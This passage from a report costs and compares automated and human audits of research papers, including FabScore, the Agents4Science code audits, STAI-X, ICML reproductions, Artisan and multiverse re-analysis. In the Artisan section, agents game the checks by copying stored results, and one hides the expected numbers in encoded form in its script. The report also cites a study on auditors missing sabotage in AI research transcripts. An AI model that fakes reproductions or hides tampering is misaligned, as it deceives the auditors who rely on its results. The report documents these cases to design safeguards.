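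Reviewing the manuscripts alone would have missed most of these problems. Chen and colleagues compared FabScore's flags with the reviews that three language models had written for Agents4Science. Those reviews criticised 142 of the 1,027 mismatched claims (13.8%), and 10.2% of the experiment mismatches. When the reviewers caught a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself.

### People checked the flags, but not the passes

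To check whether the flags were right, Chen and colleagues took 30 papers at random from the five sources and ran FabScore on them with two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4). Two people with AI research experience judged each flag independently, then discussed it until they agreed.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by people | 142 | 270 |
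| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Right kind of mismatch, among confirmed flags | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered precision critical, which makes sense if a flag may lead to an accusation of misconduct. But Codex found almost twice as many real problems.

The counts are broadly comparable. Both agents worked on the same 30 papers with the same definitions, and a flag counted as confirmed even if the agent named the wrong kind of mismatch. The main uncertainty is that each agent extracts its own list of claims by default, so Codex may have split some results more finely. The extraction rules are fairly mechanical (one claim for each number in a table, for instance), so this probably doesn't explain a gap of 128.

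If the counts are comparable, the 30 papers contain at least 270 real mismatches, and Claude Code found at most

$$\frac{142}{270} \approx 53\%$$

of them. The share would be lower if Claude Code had found problems that Codex missed, because the total would then exceed 270. With no overlap at all, the total would be 412 and Claude Code's share 34%. Any mismatch that both agents missed would lower its recall further.

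The 21.2% mismatch rate for the full study is therefore probably an underestimate. If the same ratio held across all 144 papers, the true rate would be at least about 40%. This extrapolation is rough because the 30 papers weren't typical. Claude Code raised 4.8 flags per paper on them, compared with 10.3 per paper in the full study.

The validation can't measure either agent's actual recall, because nobody checked the claims that FabScore didn't flag. Chen and colleagues explain that finding every mismatch by hand would take too much labour. At 48 claims a paper, the 30 papers would have about 1,450 claims, ten times the number that Claude Code flagged. Checking a random sample of the unflagged claims would have taken far less labour and given a rough estimate of recall.

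Without such a check, "verified" means only that an agent judged the evidence it found to be sufficient. FabScore's precision may also be slightly overstated, because the people judging its flags could see its verdicts and explanations.

For an auditor on a budget, Codex may be the better choice despite its false alarms. The specialists in the Kim study needed about 7.3 minutes to rate one criticism. At that pace, with one person per flag, checking Claude Code's flags would take 17.5 hours and checking Codex's would take 41. That is 7.4 minutes per real problem for Claude Code and 9.1 for Codex. Each additional problem that Codex found would take about 11 minutes of checking, which is too long only if missing those problems would do little harm.

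The two agents also made different mistakes. Of Codex's 67 unconfirmed flags, 54 were on claims that the human checkers said the evidence could not settle. Those claims may well be wrong, but Codex treated weak evidence as proof. Claude Code usually erred by stopping early. In 18 cases it reported that a number conflicted with the logs but missed the underlying problem in the code. Those flags were still correct, but someone who only corrected the number in the paper would leave the faulty experiment in place.

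### Automatic code audits at Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference ran its own automatic audits. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete and 48 were accepted. On the conference's *Paper Submissions* page, the organisers list the result of an "agentic audit" of the code, with a link to the full report where there is one. They don't give the cost of these audits.

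In these audits, an agent looks through the project and writes a long report with a list of concerns and an overall rating, rather than judging every number as FabScore does. The time needed to act on a report therefore depends largely on how easily a person can check each concern.

Some concerns are quick to check. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) for submission 295 gives the submission, a paper on discovering catalysts, the highest risk rating, "critical". The paper reports results from quantum-mechanical simulations, but the audit cites the lines where the program generates random numbers instead. A reader can check those lines in a minute or two.

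Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213, a paper on investment in office buildings, has a "high" rating, mainly because the evaluation code uses only the last layer of a neural network and skips the two before it. The auditor concluded that the program would produce wrong results. But the auditor also wrote that the last layer expects 64 inputs and the program passes it 14, so the calculation should crash. Running that line would have settled the point in seconds. If it does crash, a person should ask the authors how they got any numbers from this code, rather than whether their numbers are slightly off.

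The audit of Submission 284 raised a false alarm. The submission describes the system that Jiang, Feng and colleagues use in *BadScientist* to test whether AI-written papers with no real experiments can fool AI reviewers. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), Claude Code objected that the program called for models named "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", which it said did not exist "as of January 2025". The report is dated 14 October 2025. By then GPT-5 was available and had served as one of the conference's three AI reviewers, as Bianchi and colleagues describe.

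Claude Code rated this mistake "critical" and based further claims and advice on it. It gave the model names as a reason the results were unlikely to be reproducible, told reviewers to demand an explanation, and drafted a question for the authors about what the names really meant. A reviewer who followed the advice would write to the authors, wait for an answer and then reconsider the overall rating of "high". If that took the reviewer and an author 15 minutes each, it would cost $25 at the $50 an hour used earlier.

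The report lists seven red flags. Three are reasonable: the results are stored only on an outside website, the code that calculated the paper's statistics is missing, and the data used to calibrate the reviewers is missing. Claude Code itself describes three others as expected, such as the empty fields where users enter their own access keys. The seventh is the false alarm about model names. A busy reader might recognize that mistake immediately and then distrust the three reasonable points too.

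In this case the false alarm came too late to affect the decision. The organisers had released their decisions on 5 October, according to the conference website, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). Authors do seem to value the audits, however. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the team behind an accepted paper mentions that the paper passed one.

This probably happened because the model's training data ended before these names became public. Other reports show signs of the same problem with dates. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) for submission 157 is dated October 2024, almost a year before the submission deadline. The error isn't consistent, though, and the audit of submission 213 mentions ChatGPT-5 without flagging it. Giving the auditor today's date and a list of current models, or letting it search the web, would cost little and might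 prevent most of these false alarms.

FabScore could make the same mistake. Under its instructions, the agent should treat a model or dataset as fabricated if the name has never existed in the place the paper cites, but not if the name existed once and has since disappeared. The agent still has to distinguish the two cases. A mistake about one model could affect many claims, because FabScore would flag every number produced with it. About 45 of the experiment mismatches involve a model or dataset that FabScore judged unavailable.

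The conference audits also underrated at least one serious problem. Submission 325, an accepted paper, describes a system for supervising AI agents and reports 95% accuracy. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* (2024) for the paper notes that the stored results show 76.7%, and that the components meant to verify the agents' work rely on keyword matching and random numbers. Yet the overall rating is only "medium", partly because the code is complete and well organised. Anyone reading the reports from the highest rating down would reach the false alarm about GPT-5 before this one.

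## Auditing every paper at a conference: STAI-X 2026

STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference, audited all 36 of its accepted papers before publication and kept any paper with an unresolved problem out of the proceedings. It included the authors in the audit, unlike FabScore and the Agents4Science audits, where the auditor couldn't tell whether someone had forgotten to upload a missing script or had never written it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, by Yukun Dong and Linjun Zhang of Rutgers University and Tian Zheng of Columbia University, describes the STAI-X process.

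These were ordinary conference papers, so the results show what an audit costs when someone can answer questions, which may not be the case for an AI-generated paper.

### From checklist to closed request

Authors first filled in a checklist with one row for each table or figure that reported an experiment. Each row gave the command that reproduces the result, the expected output and running time, and how closely a new run should match. They also declared whether their code and data could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explained any gap, such as data they couldn't share.

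The 36 papers had 133 results to check, 74 of them figures and 59 tables. A main agent gave each result to a separate checker agent, which had 30 minutes to find the relevant code, compare it with the paper and run what it could. For each result $i$, the checker recorded

$$S_i = (E_i, F_i, M_i)$$

where $E_i$ is whether the run produced any new numbers or plot data, $F_i$ lists findings such as missing code or too little time, and $M_i$ is whether the output matched the paper. A verifier agent then corrected any findings that the evidence didn't support and decided whether to ask the authors for anything:

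$$A_i = q(S_i, D_i, B, P)$$

Here $D_i$ is what the authors had declared about that result, $B$ is the audit's budget and running conditions, and $P$ is the conference's policy. The function $q$ stands for the verifier's judgment under written rules, so it isn't a calculation that someone could repeat exactly.

Two cases show why the verifier needed the declarations. In one, the code ran only a single-city demonstration, but the authors had said so in advance, and the verifier requested nothing. In the other, the authors had estimated a running time of five hours, far beyond the limit, but the checker found that the core code was missing. The verifier requested that code even though nobody was going to run the full experiment.

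Human reviewers approved each request before the authors saw it. They also compared the newly generated plots with the figures in the papers, because the team didn't want to rely on an agent for that. The reviewers sent 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, and nine of those were about a single paper.

All ten groups of authors updated their code, four added data and two revised their manuscripts. A second audit checked the replies and recommended closing 15 of the 20 requests. For nine of those, the agent had run the code successfully, and for the other six it had confirmed only that the missing code was now there. Human reviewers closed two of the remaining five requests without hearing from the authors again. In one of these two, the agent had missed a calculation that was in another part of the repository. The last three closed after the authors explained further.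 Some results remained unreproduced after all 20 requests were closed, because closing a request meant only that the authors had done what the conference asked.

### What the audit cost

| Stage | Papers | Model | Median time per paper | Mean tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 36 | GPT-5.5 | not reported | logs missing |
| Second audit, after replies | 10 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 21.9 min | 13.09 million |
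| Repeats of the first audit | the same 10 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.1 min | 25.13 million |

Running commands took 6.34 hours in the first audit, or less than 11 minutes per paper. If every checker had run code for its full 30 minutes, the total would have been 66.5 hours. The time limit therefore kept the computing bill very small, but it also prevented the checkers from running the longer experiments.

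The token logs for the first audit are missing, so the best guide to its cost is a later experiment by Dong, Zhang and Zheng. They used a newer model to repeat the audit several times on the ten papers that had received requests. Those papers aren't a random sample. They had about as many results each as the other 26, but their known problems could raise or lower the cost, since an agent may spend a long time investigating a discrepancy or stop early because the code is missing.

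If the other papers took a similar number of tokens to audit, auditing the whole conference once would take about 900 million. The second audits added about 130 million. The mean of 25.13 million is two and a half times the 10 million that Yue and colleagues allowed per paper in the FactReview study. The mean is about twice what *Spark-to-Paper* used to generate a paper, but only a fifth of what FARS used. An audit this thorough could easily use more tokens than generating a simple paper did.

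Dong, Zhang and Zheng don't report enough to calculate a reliable dollar figure. They give no price, don't separate input from output tokens, and don't say what share of input tokens the provider had cached. At the GPT-6 Sol rates given earlier, the cost of the same number of tokens could therefore vary severalfold.

Checking a reply used about as many tokens as checking a result from scratch. The repeated audits of the ten papers used about 6.4 million tokens for each of the 39 results, and the second audit used about 6.5 million for each of the 20 requests. An unnecessary request therefore wastes a lot of computation as well as people's time.

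The paper doesn't report how much time human reviewers or authors spent. At the 7.3 minutes per criticism in the Kim study, ruling on 20 requests twice would take reviewers about five hours. This is probably too low, because the STAI-X reviewers also compared plots, discussed fixes with authors and in at least one case ran a demonstration themselves. The paper also doesn't report how many proposed requests the reviewers rejected, so it's unclear how much the approval step changed.

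### Why a failed run is a poor alarm

Investigating whatever failed to run, the simplest way to use an execution agent, would have wasted most of the reviewers' time at STAI-X. Execution failed for 85 of the 133 results, and the verifier decided that 68 of those needed nothing from the authors. Of the 48 results that ran successfully, three still needed a correction or an explanation because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

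If the 20 results that needed author action count as the real problems, a failed run has

$$\text{precision} = \frac{17}{85} = 20\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{17}{20} = 85\%$$

Picking results at random would have given a precision of 15%, so knowing that a run failed adds very little. Checking all 85 failures at 7.3 minutes each would take a person about ten hours, compared with under two and a half for the 20 actual requests, and would still miss three problems.

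Most failures had more to do with the audit than with the paper. An execution counted as failed whenever it produced no new numbers or plot data, even if the agent had skipped the experiment because it would take too long. The most common finding, for 68 results in 27 papers, was that full reproduction wouldn't fit the available time or resources. Only six of those results had a problem worth raising with the authors. (These 68 results are a different set from the 68 failures that needed no action.)

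However, a number can still be wrong even if the audit requested nothing from the authors. For the 68 failed checks that needed no action, the audit had no new output to compare with the paper. A conference may reasonably accept that, since it needs to know whether the authors have something to fix, but someone auditing for fabrication should count those results as unverifiable. The audit produced new evidence from execution for only 48 of the 133 results, or 36%, and some of those runs covered only part of an experiment.

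### What the checklists saved

To see whether the checklists helped, Dong, Zhang and Zheng audited the ten papers again, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for author action in 84 of 117 assessments (71.8%) with blank checklists and 68 of 117 (58.1%) with completed ones. The highest count in a single repeat with completed checklists (25 of 39) was below the lowest with blank ones (27).

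The checklists saved work in planning. One group of authors estimated that the first stage of their experiment would take six to ten hours, and gave a separate command for the analysis that followed. All three agents with the completed checklist skipped the first stage and went straight to the analysis, where they found that a script was missing. The checklists also saved work in interpreting failures, because a limitation the authors had already explained no longer looked like a defect.

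The saving is 16 requests over 30 paper audits, or roughly one for every two papers. Each avoided request would save about 6.5 million tokens of rechecking. If it also saved a reviewer and an author 15 minutes each, their time would be worth about $13 per paper at the $50 an hour used earlier.

Filling in the forms also takes time. At ten minutes for each of the 133 rows, authors would spend 22 hours in total, worth about $31 per paper. On these rough guesses, the checklists take more human time than the avoided requests save. They would still appeal to a conference, because the authors do the extra work. Any attempt to save money through better preparation shifts the burden in the same way. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of reproducible research materials, counts model savings only for the people who reproduce the work later, and treats preparation and human review as separate costs.

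A fuller accounting would also include the time agents save by not searching for code, but the paper doesn't report time or tokens separately for completed and blank forms.

Some of the missing requests may also reflect problems that the auditors missed. In the form they completed, the authors instructed auditors to assemble one table's numbers from saved results, and all three agents with the form did only that. One of the agents without it checked how the authors had generated the underlying data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The form made the audit cheaper because the agents who followed it skipped the check that revealed this discrepancy.

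The agent's judgments varied even with the same form. In three identical audits, it marked 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results as needing action. Comparing several audits would give a more dependable answer, but three runs would use about 75 million tokens per paper, not counting any follow-up.

### When there is no author to ask

At STAI-X, every request went to a person who could look for a missing file or remember why they had done something. One reviewer asked which configuration and label files belonged to a demonstration. The author replied within six hours, and the reviewer ran the demonstration and closed the request within 15 hours of asking.

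The person who submits an AI-generated paper may know little more about it than the reviewer does, because the paper can be produced without anyone reading its code. Raffel (2026) reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that coding agents can produce workshop-quality papers with minimal human intervention. In Raffel's own trials, an agent given a few example papers and a generic outline of the research process could produce a plausible submission after a few hours on a GPU machine.

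A producer could pass the reviewer's question back to the agent, but if a script is missing, the agent may write a new one. If the new script produces the paper's number, the auditor learns that the number can be obtained, but not whether the paper's number came from an experiment. This problem could be common, since 14 of the 20 requests at STAI-X concerned missing code. Without the original files, the auditor could not verify those results, however much they spent.

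AI-generated papers have a potential advantage because the research system can automatically record its commands and outputs and use them to fill in much of a checklist. The danger is that a model writes the explanations instead, since a system that produces a false result could also produce a persuasive reason for not checking it. Dong, Zhang and Zheng describe an earlier adversarial test of a system that assessed authors' answers to a NeurIPS checklist. Rewriting the explanations made the assessments more favourable, even though the manuscripts stayed the same.

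A conference can still protect its budget by refusing any paper whose producer can't answer a reasonable request, as STAI-X was prepared to do. That shifts the burden of poor records to the producer. But it would exclude some correct papers, and it does nothing about papers posted online without going through a conference.

### MLSys and the ICML reproductions

The costs of similar audits at other conferences are even harder to establish. At MLSys 2026, a machine learning systems conference, an agent checked papers' code, the authors fixed or clarified the problems it found, and the agent checked again. For some papers, the agent read training logs supplied by the authors instead of repeating the training, so its verdict on those papers depends on the logs being genuine. Dong, Zhang and Zheng describe the project but give no costs.

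The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions project was much larger and relied on volunteers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They produced 6,816 logbooks, or records of attempted reproductions, covering 35,908 claims. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) reproduced fully.

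The only published cost is the organisers' subsidy. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, and Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) notes that all 750 places were taken two days after the start. The subsidy therefore came to at most $15,000, or less than $7 per paper. This excludes participants' model subscriptions, any other computing they paid for and all their time. If each logbook took a participant only one hour, each paper would need about three hours of labour, worth $150 at the usual $50 an hour.

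An average would also hide big differences in depth. In the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge's *Falsification logbook* (2026), one participant rejected all six claims listed for a paper by doing arithmetic on the paper's own figures. One claim was that performance dropped by 45%, but the participant calculated about 35%. The check took a few seconds on an ordinary processor and ran none of the paper's experiments. This is a sensible first step, but it shouldn't be counted as the same kind of audit as one that involves training a model.

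Volunteers also duplicated one another's work, with about three logbooks per paper on average. The duplication was useful because it exposed conflicts between independent teams' results on 242 papers, but someone still has to work out which team was right. Abid notes that later review disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

### Two systems with published prices

Two papers on research systems for auditing code do report spending on models. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, which writes a script to regenerate one table of a paper. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ArtifactCopilot, which reviews all the code and data that come with a paper and recommends a quality badge.

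| | STAI-X repeats | Artisan | ArtifactCopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check covers | a paper, about four results | one table | one code package |
| Model | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash |
| Mean model cost | not reported | $0.45 | $0.125 |
| Mean tokens | 25.13 million | 479,000 | not reported |
| Median time | 40.1 min | 27.9 min | not reported |

Artisan used about a thirteenth as many tokens per table as the STAI-X audit used per result. This is partly because Artisan stopped at 30 steps or $1 per table, whereas STAI-X used a very high reasoning setting and a second agent to verify each finding. Artisan's papers were also much easier to reproduce. Baek and Pradel started with 114 software engineering papers whose code had earned a badge. They removed those that needed GPUs, commercial model services or more than eight hours, along with those not packaged in Docker, a tool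 that bundles a program with the software it needs. Baek then tried to reproduce the remaining 32 by hand, spending up to eight hours on each, and kept the 23 with at least one table that could be reproduced.

The 60 test tables cost about $27, and Artisan reproduced 44 of them, so each success cost about $0.61. Failures were more expensive, with a median cost of $0.67 when the numbers didn't match and $0.78 when the script crashed, compared with $0.32 for a full reproduction. An auditor who had to audit all 114 papers would therefore probably pay more per attempt and get fewer answers.

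Artisan also shows that a safeguard against copying can be cheap. Agents often "reproduced" a table by copying results already stored in the repository, and in early tests one encoded the expected numbers to hide them in its script. Artisan therefore replaces the digits in the target table with question marks, reruns each script in a fresh environment, and has a second model reject scripts that merely copy stored results. Adding the second model reduced the number of copies from 21 of the 60 final scripts to two, and raised the mean cost per table from $0.43 to $0.45. The time rose more, from 32 to 48 minutes, because the agents had to run the experiments.

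An auditor still needs to read a script that passes. Artisan shows its agent which numbers match the paper, and the agent keeps trying to match the rest. For one table, the original code recorded statistical results before applying a necessary correction, while the paper reported corrected values. The agent added the missing step and passed, which confirmed the paper's numbers but also repaired a bug that an auditor would want to know about. Matching numbers also don't rule out invented data, because half of the reference scripts that Baek and Pradel wrote for the tables skip slow experiments and work from stored raw data.

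ArtifactCopilot is cheaper partly because its task is easier. To earn the "Functional" badge, a package needs one representative run whose output relates to at least one method, claim or result in the paper, and nobody has to check the other numbers. The agent also stops early if the files are unavailable, which avoids paying for an audit that can't succeed. On 60 packages, its recommendations matched human evaluators' badges 70.56% of the time.

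Some rival agents cost less per run than ArtifactCopilot, but failed runs can raise the cost of a completed review. ExecutionAgent cost 9.3 cents per run but failed to complete 45% of its runs, so each completed review cost about 17 cents. ArtifactCopilot completed every run, at 12.5 cents each. Codex was still cheaper, at about 5 cents per completed review, and agreed with the human evaluators almost as often. Results varied between runs here too, with ArtifactCopilot giving the same badge all three times for only 32 of the 60 packages.

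As in the FactReview study, human time costs far more than the model. At $50 an hour, 12.5 cents pays for nine seconds of a reviewer's time. EuroSys 2025, a computer systems conference, needed 98 people to evaluate papers' code, and Wu and colleagues note that each committee member typically handles one to three packages. Experienced researchers to whom they gave ArtifactCopilot's reports felt more confident in their reviews and agreed with the report in 15 of 16 cases. But Wu and colleagues didn't report how long the reviews took, so we don't know whether a conference using the reports could manage with a smaller committee.

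## Human teams and AI agents re-analysing empirical papers

The deepest audits involve re-analysing a paper's data to check whether its conclusion holds under other defensible choices of analysis. The best cost data are for papers in economics and neighbouring fields that people wrote and published with their data and code. AI-generated papers with poorer files would probably cost more to re-analyse.

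### A day's work for a team of three

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, timed 288 researchers at seven one-day events in 2024. They split the researchers into 103 teams of about three and randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and couldn't read the article, code or data themselves.

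Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few key results, look for coding errors, and run up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| People | 92 | 93 | 103 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
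| Mean time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Person-hours per successful reproduction | 3.8 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The person-hours are the average team size multiplied by the average time. For the human-only teams, this is

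$$\frac{92}{33} \times \frac{82}{60} \approx 3.8$$

At the $50 an hour used earlier, a successful reproduction cost about $190 for a human-only team and $440 for an AI-led one. These figures leave out the teams that failed. If those teams worked about as long as the successful ones, including them raises the cost per success to about $205 (4.1 person-hours) for human-only teams and $1,200 (about 24 person-hours) for AI-led teams.

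Even $190 is low, because the organisers had already reproduced the chosen results with only minor changes, such as updating file paths. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks.

The human-only teams reported a total of 56 major errors, which are errors that could affect the claims being tested. The AI-assisted teams reported 26 and the AI-led teams reported eight. If every team had stayed for the full seven hours, finding each major error would have taken the human-only teams about 11.5 person-hours, the AI-assisted teams 25 and the AI-led teams 90. These figures are upper limits because teams could leave early and also worked on two other tasks.

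Even so, the average team missed about 85% of the coding errors that the organisers knew about in advance. Human-only teams did better than AI-led teams by about 15 percentage points, but they still missed most of the errors. A full day of one team's time is worth about $980, so the audit was expensive and still couldn't support a conclusion that a paper had no coding errors. Deliberate tampering is also hard to catch. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that auditors with AI help and 90 minutes of active time per research trace did not do significantly better than chance at telling tampered projects from untampered ones.

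The AI-led teams' 37% success rate is weak evidence about current agents, although Brodeur and colleagues treat these teams as an approximation of autonomous AI. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, and people had to upload the files and sometimes run ChatGPT's code on their own computers. As a result, this condition took the most human time even though it involved the least human judgment. Brodeur and colleagues describe the result as probably a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do.

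### The FABRIC estimate

A newer project suggests that coding agents can save people a lot of time, although nobody timed the same work done without them. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, used Claude Code to repeat published experiments on FABRIC, a network of computers that researchers can configure for their own experiments.

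| Case | Papers | Hours with AI | Manual hours (estimated) | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling internet traffic | 4 | 12 | 70 | $8 |
| Molecular simulation | 1 | 6 | 25 | $10 |
| Genomics | 1 | 10 | 60 | $16 |
| Total | 6 | 28 | 155 | $34 |

The saving is fourfold to sixfold in each case. The hours with AI are researchers' time, including time spent reviewing code and correcting the agent. At $50 an hour, that time costs $1,400, about forty times the model bill, so cheaper models would barely change the total cost.

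The manual hours are the weak part of this estimate. The people who ran the AI-assisted experiments recalled how long similar work had taken them, and Thareja and colleagues warn that these recollections may be too high. The researchers regard the fourfold to sixfold figure as a rough indication rather than a measured speedup. A saving of that size isn't implausible, given that FactReview's reports cut review time to about a quarter. But in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, which timed both groups, AI assistance saved no time.

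Better models may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Brodeur's teams had code that ran almost as supplied, so an assistant had little to speed up. The FABRIC work involved setting up clusters of machines, resolving software conflicts and writing dozens of scripts, which agents do well.

The agent still needed expert help. In the genomics case, it first ran some analyses on reduced datasets, which gave statistically meaningless results, and it couldn't work out what order to run the original scripts in. A biologist had to explain which inputs went into which script. The FABRIC team also included the genomics paper's lead author, and an auditor of an AI-generated paper is unlikely to have that kind of help. Even with it, some conclusions were impossible to check because the public data were incomplete.

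### Running the analyses that the authors didn't

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many defensible versions of an analysis instead of relying on the one the authors chose. This used to take a lot of labour. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, cite a finance project in which 164 teams put about 27 person-years into analysing the same data. They built a system of AI agents to do something similar for a single paper and tested it on ten studies from a leading management journal.

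The first agent reproduces the published estimates, and the process stops if it can't. A second agent reads the paper, data and code and lists the choices the authors could reasonably have made differently. It proposed 138 to 266 options per paper, such as different samples, outcome definitions and control variables. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and selects the statistical test before anyone has seen a result.

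Another agent then writes a program that runs the selected combinations (called specifications), usually 100 to 250 of them. A reviewing agent checks the program and sends it back if an error would make the results untrustworthy. The last two agents compare the results with what the authors wrote and assemble a report.

The main output is the survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{specifications with the published sign and } p < 0.05}{\text{all valid specifications}}$$

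Here $p$ is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.

The ten assessments cost $553 in model use at list prices, ranging from $28 to $96 per paper with a median of $56. The agents were active for a median of 3.2 hours per paper. They ran 1,755 specifications, at about 32 cents each. Adding another specification to an existing program would probably cost much less, since most of the agents' work goes into understanding the project and deciding which alternatives are reasonable. In the earlier formula's terms, re-analysis has a high set-up cost $S$ and a low cost per check $c$.

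These prices exclude computing and human time. People set the scope, reviewed the configuration for each paper and enforced the checks between stages, but Gao and Xiao don't report how long this took. The number of agents also varies between designs. Gao and Xiao used eight sessions per paper, whereas the finance study mentioned earlier used about 88 agents for the median paper.

At $56, re-analysing a paper costs about seven times as much as generating one with *Spark-to-Paper*, but only a twentieth of what a FARS paper costs. Re-analysis can be cheaper per manuscript when mass-produced manuscripts share the same results. Novy-Marx and Velikov generated 380 finance papers from 95 sets of results, so re-analysing each set once would cost about $5,300, or $14 per manuscript.

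### What re-execution would have passed

The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, far better than the 37% in 2024, although Gao and Xiao had picked papers whose files made reproduction possible. An auditor who only re-ran the code would have passed all ten. But the survival rates ranged from zero for two papers to 78% for one of the two outcomes in another.

One paper estimated the effect of a policy that applied to whole geographic areas, but its authors calculated the uncertainty as if the policy had varied at a finer level, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. When the agents corrected for this, the $p$-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. Rerunning the original code would only have reproduced the original $p$-value. The estimated effect had the published sign in 95% of specifications but was statistically significant in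 only 3%.

Another paper used a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control had assigned a treatment at random. The agents repeatedly redrew the assignment, with no effect built in, and ran the paper's analysis on each fake experiment. The average result should have been zero, but it was about four-fifths of the published effect because the analysis hadn't removed a difference between subgroups that existed before the treatment.

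The survival rate can also overstate how robust a result is. In a third paper, 91 of 192 specifications (47%) supported the conclusion, which would place it among the stronger results if papers were ranked by survival rate alone. But 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the event that was supposed to have caused it.

Re-analysis can also strengthen a paper. One study's effect was positive in all 216 specifications, which is more reassuring than a few checks chosen by the authors, although the agents estimated the effect at about half its published size. But in five of the ten papers, the text made a specific claim about robustness or a diagnostic test that the paper's own data contradicted.

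### The price of a second opinion

The verdicts depend partly on the model. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat the whole assessment, and it reached the same overall conclusion for six of the ten papers. For the paper with random assignment, the first model found that none of the specifications survived, while the second chose a different statistical test and found that 38% did. The models usually agreed about the estimates but disagreed about which test should count.

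If the second assessment cost about as much as the first, two assessments of a typical paper would cost around $112. In four cases out of ten, someone who knows the statistical methods well would then have to decide between them, because the dispute is about which of two defensible tests suits the design.

Agents can also miss options that people would consider. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same six questions and the same kind of market data that the finance teams had analysed. The experiment cost $1,558, far less than 27 person-years of work would cost. But all 150 agents chose the same general statistical approach, and none used one that 58% of the human teams had chosen, possibly because of how the instructions described the task. In the ten assessments, when one model overlooked an important alternative, the paper appeared more robust. Combining lists from several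 models would help, but it would cost more.

The agents' own programs need auditing too. The reviewing agents in the ten assessments caught five errors serious enough to block the results and around 40 other major ones. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, the final round of checks left 108 serious findings unresolved across 69 papers, though only 14 could change an estimate. At the Kim study's 7.3 minutes per criticism, a person would need about 13 hours to go through all 108.

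Human review of flagged results could cost more than running the agents. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automated checks on 20 published studies that used SEER, a US cancer registry. The checks flagged 55 of the 579 findings that the system had fully reproduced. Experts examined ten of the flagged cases and concluded that nine didn't show a consequential problem and one needed further investigation. Ten cases are too few to estimate precision reliably. But if one flag in ten is worth pursuing and a specialist spends an hour on each flag at $50 an hour, each useful flag costs $500 in human time, about nine times the median model cost of a whole assessment.

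A low survival rate doesn't prove that a paper is wrong, since it can also reflect a small sample or an alternative analysis that doesn't suit the question. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that automated checks can help human reviewers, but calls it counterproductive to treat robustness and similar signals as necessary and sufficient tests of good science. Gao and Xiao also want authors to be able to inspect and challenge an assessment before anyone publishes it. This is fair to authors but adds the kind of correspondence that took up people's time at STAI-X.

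### Why a fixed number of robustness checks stops working

Most empirical papers include some robustness checks, but an auditor has less reason to rely on them now that an author can have an agent run hundreds of variations and report only the favourable ones. Relying on them to save money made more sense when each check took a researcher hours or days.

The economist Gabriel Sekeres and the statistician Nic Fishman developed this argument in a 2026 paper. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, gives a simplified version. Suppose a journal asks for $k$ favourable checks, and the author privately runs $n$ checks to find them. Once the author succeeds, the probability that the claim is true is

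$$P = \frac{qT}{qT + (1-q)F}$$

- $q$ is the probability that the claim is true before anyone sees the checks.
- $T$ is the chance of getting at least $k$ favourable results from $n$ checks if the claim is true.
- $F$ is the same chance if the claim is false.

As $n$ grows, an author becomes almost certain to find $k$ favourable results whether or not the claim is true. Both $T$ and $F$ approach 1, so $P$ falls back to $q$ and the checks give the reader no information.

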